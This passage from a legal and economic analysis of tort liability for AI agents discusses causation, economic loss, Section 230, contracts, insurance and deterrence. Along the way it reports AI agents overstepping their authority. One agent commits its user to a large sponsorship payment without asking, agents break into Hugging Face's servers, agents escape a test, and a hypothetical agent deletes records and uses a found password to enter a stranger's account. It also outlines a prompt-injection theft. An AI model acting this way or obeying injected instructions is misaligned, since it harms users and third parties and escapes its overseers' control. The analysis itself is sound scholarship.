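Yao applies them to a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

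Buying a sponsorship was a way to reach the goal Heyneman had set, so this was not drift. But he hadn't asked for a sponsorship, and the agent made a large financial commitment without checking with him. Yao compares him to a customer who asks an independent contractor for a result and leaves the method to the contractor. Such a customer generally isn't liable for the contractor's wrongful methods. Responsibility would fall mainly on the developer or deployer if the system had no spending limit or confirmation step. Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts.

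The comparison is flawed because a human contractor who does wrong is usually the one who pays, and an agent can't pay anybody. Yao moves the liability to the company that equipped the agent. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the law on contractors and needs a separate reason, such as a defective design or a careless failure to add a spending limit.

An ordinary jury could reach a similar result without the categories. Suppose it treated the €4,000 as Heyneman's loss, even though he attended, and assigned 50% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to him. He would be entitled to €3,200. In Florida, where defendants in negligence cases generally pay only their own shares, the developer would owe €2,000 and the deployer €1,200. In California, either company could have to pay the whole €3,200 and then seek a contribution from the other, which matters if one is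 bankrupt.

The methods differ more when an agent drifts. Yao would free the user of all responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. An ordinary jury could still blame a user who had ignored obvious warnings, which seems fairer. Yao's questions are probably most useful for identifying the evidence a jury needs before it assigns percentages of fault. The developer often holds that evidence, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor records.

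Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack is easier to divide. The agents were pursuing OpenAI's goal by means it hadn't permitted, so under Yao's rule the break-in would count as a step towards an assigned goal, not drift. OpenAI has no separate deployer or user to blame, but it might blame Hugging Face for the flaws in its software, since a claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages it receives. In Anthropic's cases, a jury would have to decide how much responsibility Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises each bear for the open internet connection.

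Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* offers another way to trace responsibility, with a graph that connects the actions of people, companies and AI systems. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The graph would help a court trace the copying back to the choices of the user, the deployer and the developer.

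Mukherjee and Chang are more pessimistic about tracing in another paper, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026). They argue that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and that strict or no-fault liability for the businesses involved should then replace the inquiry into causation. This approach is attractive when records are missing or dozens of companies' agents have interacted, but unnecessary when a log shows who set the goal, who granted the permissions and who could have stopped the agent.

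### When an outsider tampers with the agent

In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider can hide instructions in an email or web page for an agent to read and follow. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent reads such an email and sends a customer's bank details to a thief, who takes $100,000. The thief is liable but has probably disappeared.

Section 1714.46 lets the developer and the shop blame the thief, because the thief is another person. But they would struggle to argue that the theft was a superseding cause. Security researchers have warned about prompt injection since 2022, so a company that lets an agent both read strangers' emails and handle bank details should expect someone to try it. The companies would have a better defence if they had taken the usual precautions and the thief had used a method nobody knew about.

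If a jury gave the thief 70% of the blame, the developer 20% and the shop 10%, the amount the customer could collect would depend on the state. In California, the customer could collect the full $100,000 of financial loss from either company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share and juries can assign a share to a criminal, the customer would get $30,000 unless somebody found the thief. The American Law Institute recommends that a defendant who failed to protect the victim from that specific crime also be liable for the criminal's share. Without such a rule, a company could owe less when the crime it should have prevented was more serious.

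## Which losses count, and which defences could end a case early?

A claimant who proves that a developer was careless and that the harm was foreseeable can still lose, often because of the kind of harm. Herbosch points out that writing on AI liability has concentrated on physical harm, although such cases are a small fraction of AI's uses. When agents cause harm, they mostly cost people money, delete their data or expose their secrets. Negligence and products liability protect against these losses much less than against bodily injury and damage to tangible property.

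### Financial loss without physical damage

California's leading decision on pure economic loss is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). In October 2015 an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began to leak, and the Southern California Gas Company took four months to control it. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses lost customers. Enrolment at a taekwondo school collapsed, and a contractor's trade fell by a quarter. The businesses that sued claimed no injury or property damage. Justice Cuéllar wrote for a unanimous state Supreme Court that the company owed them no duty in negligence to prevent their losses, even if it had caused the leak carelessly.

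His main reason was that he could find no sensible limit on who could recover. The businesses proposed a limit of five miles from the leak, but he saw no basis for paying a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, or for excluding the shops' suppliers and staff. He also worried that a company liable to everyone in an evacuation zone would have a reason to keep the zone small. Similarly, an AI developer that had to pay every business that went offline as a precaution might have less reason to warn anyone that its agents had escaped.

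Cuéllar explains that courts presume a duty of care for injury and property damage but treat liability for purely financial loss as the exception. California's broad approach to duty in *Cabral*, the case of the truck stopped beside a freeway, therefore doesn't help someone who has only lost money.

The main exception is a "special relationship", in which the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. In *Biakanja v. Irving* (1958), a notary botched a will, and the woman who should have inherited could sue him. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder for finishing late, even though the landlord had hired the builder. Jake Moffatt's loss was purely financial too, but Moffatt was Air Canada's own customer. OpenAI's hacking test was not meant to benefit Hugging Face.

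New Jersey goes further. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours, and the state's Supreme Court let an airline sue for lost income because the railway could have identified in advance who was likely to suffer. That rule would help Hugging Face, since OpenAI's agents had already used its site in May. Hardly any other court has followed the decision, and California has refused to.

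Ramakrishnan finds some support for a wider duty in a New York case, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). An investment bank's employee had defrauded outsiders, and the state's highest court let the victims sue the bank for careless supervision because the bank knew or should have known that he might commit fraud. A developer that restarts its agents after they have taken over a server could similarly be said to know that they might cause harm. But a court would have to accept the comparison between an agent and an employee, and the law still treats an agent as a tool.

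### Is data property?

Someone whose property has been damaged can usually recover the financial losses that follow, so it matters a great deal whether deleting data counts as property damage.

American courts disagree about whether losing data or settings counts as physical damage, and most of the decisions come from outside negligence law. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut had wiped the settings from a company's computers. A federal judge in Arizona held that a machine that no longer does its job is physically damaged even if every part is intact. In *Ward General Insurance v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company whose database had crashed had suffered no "direct physical loss", because information has no physical existence. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles the question for negligence.

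In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court allowed a claim for conversion, the wrongful taking of property, over electronic records. But conversion requires a deliberate act. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither of the traditional categories. The Act was meant mainly for cryptocurrency, and nothing in it establishes that a company's files qualify.

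A claimant could also argue that deletion physically changes the disk. The developer would answer, correctly, that the disk works as well as it did before. But rejecting the claim for that reason would produce an odd rule. The owner of a shop could claim for property damage if an agent controlling a heater burned the shop's paper accounts, but would have suffered only a financial loss if the agent deleted the same accounts from a computer. The better view is that deletion damages property, with the cost of restoring a backup as the usual measure of loss.

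Like trespass, this argument fits exposed secrets less well because the original file is unchanged. The most useful precedent is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which thieves stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim for purely financial loss because the employer had collected the data and allegedly stored it carelessly. Hugging Face's users could more easily use the case against Hugging Face, which held their files, than against OpenAI, which had never undertaken to look after them.

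Cuéllar cites *Dittman* in a footnote that expressly leaves open whether the gas-leak problem of where to cut off liability exists "in cyberspace". A lawyer for Hugging Face should rely heavily on that footnote. The limits of a break-in are often clearer than those of a gas leak, because logs can show which machines an agent entered and whose files it took. A court could allow claims by those owners and refuse claims by the many businesses that merely relied on them. No California court is known to have drawn the line there.

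Without such a rule, even a serious intrusion may go uncompensated. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly breaks into a database without deleting or damaging anything, but the owner still spends heavily on investigation and security. He concludes that the owner currently can't recover these costs in tort, and that a court wanting to help would have to create a new duty of care based on the federal anti-hacking statute. Much of Hugging Face's loss is probably of this kind, apart from the machines it had to rebuild.

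### Claims that don't depend on property damage

Other theories cover financial loss directly. California's computer crime statute, CDAFA, lets an owner claim the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted data. The federal anti-hacking law also covers the cost of responding to an attack, usually if losses reach $5,000 within a year. Fraud covers money lost through a deliberate lie. Unjust enrichment and the UCL also avoid the economic loss rule, but neither gives a private claimant damages.

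The statutes and fraud generally require knowledge or intent. Negligence requires only carelessness, but it generally also requires physical damage. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer and copies files without damaging anything, and nobody at the developer knew or intended it, the stranger's claims may all fail.

Products liability doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes most pure economic loss, including the cost of a product that damages only itself. Data that a customer has added to a system is separate from the product, so the customer may be able to recover for its loss, but only if a court accepts that data is property.

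### Is an agent's output protected speech?

The US First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish speech, and courts treat an award of damages for speech as a use of that power. In *Garcia*, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all the tort claims against it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the related argument that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Supporters compare the chatbot cases with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children.

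A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. On that view, most tort claims over that output, including negligence claims, would probably fail unless the claimant could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence.

The judge in *Garcia* rejected the argument for the time being. According to Brittain (2025), she wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) are speech. But Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments...* reports that she also let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive the output. The argument from users' rights is the company's stronger one, because a court can accept it without deciding whether a model can speak. The case then settled without a final ruling on the question.

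The First Amendment defence has come up again in the federal suit over the shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject OpenAI's defence. No decision is known.

The defence is much weaker when an agent breaks into a computer. Its commands are text, but nobody reads them for their ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. OpenAI's agents went further by running code on someone else's machines.

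According to the technology policy blog Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also treated an AI agent's use of a computer as human conduct when it ruled in August 2026 that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal anti-hacking law. Techdirt adds that identifying that person can be difficult. The difficulty hardly matters for the speech defence, because no person has a free-speech right to enter a private server.

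An agent can cause harm through words, for example by sending a false report to the police or tricking an employee into revealing a password. The First Amendment gives little protection to fraud or to knowingly false police reports, though a developer would point out that it didn't know the statements were false. If an agent published an unkind but accurate article about a stranger, the developer would have a real First Amendment defence.

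The order a claimant seeks also matters. Florida objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language, and an order to change that language would restrict words directly, while an order to monitor hacking tests would not.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection doesn't extend to material the service helped to create, which seems to describe most of what a chatbot writes. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, thinks it doesn't protect AI companies, according to Reason.

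Two rulings from the same judge on the same day in March 2026 show where Section 230's protection may end. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes both cases, which concerned fraudulent share advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. The judge refused to apply Section 230 because Meta had created that material, even though the scammers had prompted it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The judge dismissed that case because the scammers alone had supplied the unlawful content.

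The *Bouck* investors lost in June anyway, because a federal securities statute barred them from bringing their case under state law. They had argued that Meta helped write the false statements, and that made the case one about misrepresentation in a sale of shares, which the statute covers.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how courts are divided on the question. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't cover an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "challenge" video to a child, because the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. That reasoning is awkward for AI developers. A company that claims an output as its own speech under the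 First Amendment weakens its argument under Section 230 that somebody else supplied it. The company could partly avoid the contradiction by relying on users' right to receive information.

Developers themselves seem to doubt the Section 230 defence. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised it in *Garcia*. The article also quoted Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, who thinks Section 230 "almost certainly" doesn't cover AI-generated content. The law firm Quinn Emanuel finds that courts in chatbot cases have mostly considered how the systems were designed and what risks were foreseeable.

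Google didn't use the defence either when the activist Robert Starbuck sued it for defamation. He alleges that its AI falsely said he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that he hadn't adequately alleged publication, damage or "actual malice", meaning knowledge that the statements were false or reckless disregard for whether they were true. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. Google had accepted for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't decide that point.

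A company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer to win. In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects that defence. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticises the court's reasoning that the section protects companies from liability but not from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms...*, worries about the cost to small services as well as large ones. The ruling makes cases in California's federal courts more likely to reach discovery.

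Section 230 has little bearing on Hugging Face's complaint, which is that OpenAI's agents broke into its machines, not that OpenAI published something. It also has little bearing on many design claims. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. A developer might raise Section 230 after a prompt injection because a thief wrote the hidden instructions, but the victim could answer that the claim is about the bad design of the agent that obeyed them.

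These questions are not yet settled. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that AI companies have raised both defences in chatbot suits, and that it is unclear how existing rules apply once an AI system acts on outside computers.

### What a contract can take away

A customer may have given up much of its claim by agreeing to the supplier's terms. Software usually comes "as is", and the terms may also cap what the supplier will pay, commonly at the fees for the past year. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually without a jury or a class action. Because the process is private, other victims may never learn what the evidence showed.

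Courts enforce most such terms between businesses, and a customer can't easily avoid them by suing for negligence. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that a borrower couldn't sue his bank for negligently handling his request to change his mortgage, because his financial loss arose from their contract.

California doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) its Supreme Court applied that rule to caps on liability as well as complete exclusions. The state's courts also generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. Children can usually cancel contracts they have made, which matters in the chatbot cases.

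An arbitration clause does not necessarily protect every company connected with a service. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, although the judge dismissed their antitrust claim for other reasons.

Customers have less success using a supplier's terms against it. The *Bouck* investors argued that Meta's rules against scam advertisements amounted to a promise to keep such advertisements off its platforms. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the judge read the rules as imposing duties on users and found no binding promise by Meta.

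Hugging Face might be an exception, because OpenAI was one of its customers. If OpenAI had accepted terms that forbade unauthorised access, and those terms covered what its agents did with other people's credentials, Hugging Face could sue for breach of contract. It would not have to prove carelessness or property damage.

### One agent, two victims

Suppose a bakery in California pays $12,000 a year for an agent and asks it to tidy the company's online storage. The agent deletes the bakery's own records, which cost $300,000 to rebuild. It then finds a password in an old file, uses it to get into the account of a garden centre that has never dealt with the bakery or the developer, and deletes the garden centre's records too. The garden centre spends $200,000 rebuilding them and loses $300,000 in sales. The developer had left out a confirmation step before permanent deletions, and the bakery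 had ignored advice to restrict the agent's access. A court would put 70% of the blame on the developer and 30% on the bakery.

The bakery can claim only from the developer, probably in arbitration. If the terms contain no promise about the agent's performance, it may get nothing. If it can show a broken promise, a cap set at one year's fees limits it to $12,000. To get more, it would have to show something like gross negligence and persuade the arbitrator that its records were property and that its claim went beyond the contract. It could then recover $210,000, its loss less 30% for its own carelessness.

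The garden centre agreed to no cap, disclaimer or arbitration clause, and it can sue both companies in negligence. If the court treats deleted records as damaged property, the garden centre can recover $500,000, because its lost sales followed from the damage. Under California law, it could collect the whole sum from either company. If the court treats the loss as purely economic, the garden centre will probably recover nothing in negligence. It could recover its costs of investigating and rebuilding under CDAFA, but only if it proved that the bakery or the developer knowingly accessed its account.

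The bakery's contract can still affect who finally pays the garden centre. Business terms sometimes require a customer to reimburse the supplier for claims arising from the customer's use of the product. If this contract did, the bakery could have to bear the full $500,000 as well as its own loss, a total of $788,000 after subtracting the developer's $12,000. Courts read such clauses narrowly when the supplier was careless, so the bakery would have a good chance of avoiding the developer's $350,000 share.

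Like the businesses near the gas leak, a grower who lost orders because the garden centre couldn't trade would have no negligence claim against anyone.

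## Would liability make developers more careful?

The developer in the bakery example left out a confirmation step, and the people harmed might bear most of the cost. A developer that expects this has little financial reason to add the step. Economists also compare liability rules by what they lead a company to do before anyone gets hurt.

### One safeguard under different rules

The safeguard in the earlier Hand test example costs $8 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying.

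A developer that can pay the full $1 billion would buy the safeguard under either rule. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $20 million a year in damages without the safeguard, or $18 million in total with it ($8 million for the safeguard and $10 million in damages). Under negligence, it also expects to pay $20 million without the safeguard, but only $8 million with it, because a developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and doesn't owe damages.

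Now suppose the developer can pay only $500 million before it goes bankrupt. Under strict liability, its expected damages are $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The safeguard costs another $8 million, which brings the total to $13 million, so the developer doesn't buy it. Under negligence, the developer compares $10 million in expected damages with the $8 million cost of the safeguard, so it buys the safeguard.

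The theory behind this comparison comes largely from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). A defendant is "judgment proof" if it can't pay what it owes. According to Shavell, negligence gives such a defendant more incentive to be careful than strict liability does, because proper care removes liability altogether under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

This advantage depends on victims being able to prove fault. If they succeeded only half the time, the developer with $500 million would expect to pay $5 million without the safeguard, which is less than the safeguard costs. They would have to succeed more than 80% of the time for the developer to choose the safeguard.

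The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost without and with the safeguard. It assumes that courts never blame a careful developer by mistake.

| Rule | Developer that can pay $1 billion | Developer that can pay $500 million | Amount it must be able to pay before the safeguard is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $20 million without, $18 million with | $10 million without, $13 million with | $800 million |
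| Negligence, victims always prove fault | $20 million without, $8 million with | $10 million without, $8 million with | $400 million |
| Negligence, victims prove fault half the time | $10 million without, $8 million with | $5 million without, $8 million with | $800 million |

With these figures, negligence has no advantage over strict liability if half the victims fail to prove fault. That strengthens the case for Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which would make fault easier to prove. A products liability claim over a defective design should have similar effects to negligence, because courts usually weigh the same costs and benefits. Such a claim may work better in California, where the maker has to justify its design.

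A rich developer can have incentives as weak as a poor one's if the law doesn't compensate some of the harm. If half of the $1 billion were uncompensated financial loss, the developer's expected damages would be $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. Under strict liability, it would again not buy the safeguard. Under negligence it still would, if the court counted the whole loss when deciding what care was reasonable. Since AI agents mostly cause financial loss, uncompensated losses may weaken incentives more often than bankruptcy does.

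Negligence has a different weakness, which Weil emphasises. Suppose a testing programme is worth $15 million a year to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Even with the safeguard, the programme costs $18 million a year including the remaining harm, so the developer ought to stop it. Strict liability would make a developer that can pay in full stop. Under negligence, the developer would pay only the $8 million for the safeguard and carry on. But if the developer could pay only $500 million, strict liability would do worse than negligence, because the developer would run the programme without the safeguard, at an expected cost to itself of $10 million.

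A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, disputes Shavell's ranking of the two rules. Shavell assumed for simplicity that care takes effort rather than money. The later paper finds that if care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. One reason is that a company that later goes bankrupt has bought its safeguards partly with money its victims would otherwise have received. In the example above, this effect saves the developer only 1% of $8 million, or $80,000 a year, which is far too little to make the safeguard worth buying under strict liability.

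### Disasters that no developer could pay for

The largest developers could pay $1 billion, so for them the problem starts with much bigger disasters. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the chance of this is 2%. The developer can choose among three sets of precautions:

- basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster
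- advanced precautions cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance
- comprehensive precautions cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% chance.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to go beyond the basic precautions, but that the strength of this incentive depends on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. His figures support only part of this argument. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic precautions, which cost it $60 million including its expected losses. If a court applying negligence required the advanced precautions, the developer would adopt them because they would cost it $50 million, less than the $60 million for the basic ones.

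But the Hand test requires the comprehensive precautions, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million in expected harm. If a developer had to spend $200 million to satisfy the court, it would save money by keeping the basic precautions and risking bankruptcy. In this case, the developer would take better precautions if the court required less. Neither rule makes the comprehensive precautions worthwhile for the developer, because it expects to lose only $100 million even with no precautions. This strengthens the case for regulation or for Weil's punitive damages.

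Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence gives a company's lawyers more influence over safety. They can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards will help protect the company in court, an argument he says they can't make under strict liability. He overstates this a little, because safeguards still reduce payouts under strict liability by preventing accidents. But the lawyers' argument is more persuasive under negligence, where safeguards could remove the liability completely.

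Liability can even make a failing company more reckless. Suppose a developer with $500 million expects to lose a $1 billion lawsuit in two years. If it does nothing, its owners will lose everything. A rushed product launch with a 10% chance of earning $2 billion would appeal to them, because they would have nothing more to lose from another accident. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection", a term from finance, and worries that a developer in financial trouble might race even faster to build more powerful AI. He suggests that negligence liability might reduce the temptation, because the developer would still have some chance of winning the lawsuit and wouldn't want to look careless before the trial.

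### Taking profits and giving orders

A developer that skips the safeguard saves $8 million a year. If a court takes away one year's saving only when harm occurs, and the chance of harm is 2%, the developer expects to give back $160,000. It therefore has almost as much reason to skip the safeguard as if there were no remedy. To remove the incentive, the court would have to take $400 million after an accident, 50 times the yearly saving.

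This seems to contradict Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's claim that taking away the profit removes the reason for harmful conduct. But they were writing about social media platforms, which earn money from harmful posts every day, so a court can take those earnings without waiting for a rare accident.

For disgorgement to work on AI safety, a court would have to take the $8 million saving from any developer that ran the test without the safeguard, whether or not an agent escaped. Even then, a developer with only a 50% chance of getting caught would keep half the money on average. An unharmed private claimant would also struggle to show that the saving came at its expense, so a public authority would probably have to bring the case. A court could instead take some of the developer's wider profits after an accident, but it would need a reason to attribute those profits to skipping the safeguard.

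Civil penalties already apply to conduct, but they may be too small to deter it. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, a court would have to find 3,200 violations to cancel out an $8 million saving. That is more than four times the number of agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

An injunction can work even if the developer has little money and the accident is unlikely. No threat of damages would persuade a developer with only $100 million to install the safeguard, because it would expect to lose just $2 million a year without it. If a judge orders the developer to install it, however, it has to comply or risk mounting fines and even jail for the people responsible.

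A judge might order the wrong thing. The Hand example also included a second safeguard, which costs $8 million a year but prevents only $5 million in expected harm. A developer facing damages would rightly leave it out, but one under a court order to install it would waste $3 million a year until somebody persuaded the judge to change the order. An order to stop hacking tests altogether could do more harm, since developers use the tests to learn what their models can do.

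A claimant also has to learn of the danger in time. Outsiders heard about the escapes of May and June only after the attack on Hugging Face, so none of them could have asked a judge to keep the test switched off in July. An order against one developer also doesn't bind its rivals.

### Would insurance help?

Insurance could give a developer with limited assets the same incentives as a richer one, but such a developer has little reason to buy it. Without the safeguard, insuring fully against the $1 billion harm would cost at least $20 million a year. A developer that can pay only $500 million would spend half of that premium insuring losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

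A law could require developers to buy full liability insurance. If the insurer could check for the safeguard, it would charge about $20 million without it and $10 million with it. The developer would then spend $8 million on the safeguard to save $10 million on the premium. If the insurer couldn't check, it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the developer would have no reason to buy the safeguard. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion about compulsory insurance in general in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

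In his earlier paper, Shavell explains that an insurer can easily confirm that a company has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well it trains its staff. An insurer could similarly confirm that a sandbox has live alarms, but would find it much harder to tell whether months of training had taught a model to cheat.

A law could instead require developers to own enough assets to pay for a serious accident, but that would exclude some careful companies. A start-up that could pay for the safeguard and the $10 million in expected harm might be worth running even if it didn't have $1 billion in assets.

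Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves a business less able to compensate victims, but it may also make the business more careful because its own money is at stake. By contrast, a start-up called Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before insuring it, which is the kind of checking Shavell's theory requires. But a chatbot's error rate is much easier to measure than the chance that an agent will break into a stranger's computers.

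Abraham and Sharkey argue that the availability of insurance will affect how much AI liability it is reasonable to impose. But insurers need to know how much liability courts will impose before they can set prices. Compulsory insurance would probably also need an upper limit, because Anthropic has warned investors that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Competition and the lawsuit over slowing down

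Now suppose the developer has a competitor. Both can pay damages in full, and each must decide whether to buy the $8 million safeguard. A developer without it can release products sooner and take $5 million a year in profit from a rival that has it.

Under strict liability, each developer has a total cost of $18 million if both buy the safeguard. If only one drops it, that developer's cost falls to $15 million, which is $20 million in expected damages minus the $5 million it takes from its rival. Each therefore has a reason to drop the safeguard, and if both do, each pays $20 million. Under negligence, each pays $8 million if both buy the safeguard. Dropping it would raise a developer's cost to $15 million, so neither has a reason to drop it.

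Where liability doesn't solve this problem, developers might try to do so by agreement, but competition law is an obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they accuse the companies of making subscriptions less valuable by illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

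The subscribers say the companies made the agreement mostly on 12 September. That day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. Amodei had seen the legal problem and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin the work.

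*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is the problem in the two-developer example. The staff asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and the subscribers say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

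The companies can argue that publicly praising a rival's essay isn't an agreement with that rival. They would find it harder to argue that a slowdown is lawful because it is safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. No ruling in the subscribers' case is known.

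Huamani reports that the subscribers don't object if a company slows down on its own. Negligence law is compatible with that position because it pushes each developer separately towards the same precautions. The suit could still do harm if it made companies afraid to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. Amodei's proposed waiver would help prevent that, and it wouldn't have to cover agreements about when to release products.

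### Would developers stop looking for danger?

Ramakrishnan worries most that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Thorough testing creates records that can help a company prove it took reasonable care. But the same records can help a claimant show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

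Suppose a developer suspects that its agents have entered other companies' computers. If it searches its logs and reports what it finds, it expects to pay $20 million. If it doesn't search, the victims have a 10% chance of tracing the intrusions to it, so its expected payment is $2 million. Not searching therefore saves it an expected $18 million, plus the cost of the search.

Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially bad for AI. Regulators press the makers of cars and chemicals to test their products and report dangers, but he sees no comparable system for AI. The public also depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks, because developers have most of the expertise and information.

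Ramakrishnan says that strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Developers could be held liable without evidence of carelessness, but such evidence could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability can also give a developer more reason to avoid evidence of causation. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own servers, the logs may prove that the model was used. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, the victims may never find out which model the criminal used. Strict liability therefore rewards releasing the weights, which is riskier. Under negligence, the developer would have to consider that a jury might find the release itself careless.

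Lawsuits also reveal information when claimants have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies which found that companies fear litigation's damage to their reputation more than the money they might have to pay.

Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could change the incentives by imposing extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose a harm, or at least to make reasonable efforts to do so. In the example above, total damages would have to reach $200 million, ten times the normal amount, before failing to investigate cost the developer as much as investigating. Extra damages could also apply to developers that hadn't hired independent investigators, and their directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe. Another proposal would penalise a developer for leaving out a safeguard that a comparable rival already used, if the safeguard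 might have prevented the catastrophe.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do. This is a significant concession from the leading defender of negligence, who argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now says that dangerous capabilities are emerging.

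The events of 2026 only partly support his fears. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins despite the risk of lawsuits. But OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and nobody knows how many incidents other developers have chosen not to look for.

### What lawsuits did to medical devices

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence on how lawsuits affect new technology. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied 45 leading device companies between 1995 and 2020, matching large groups of product liability lawsuits with the companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices.

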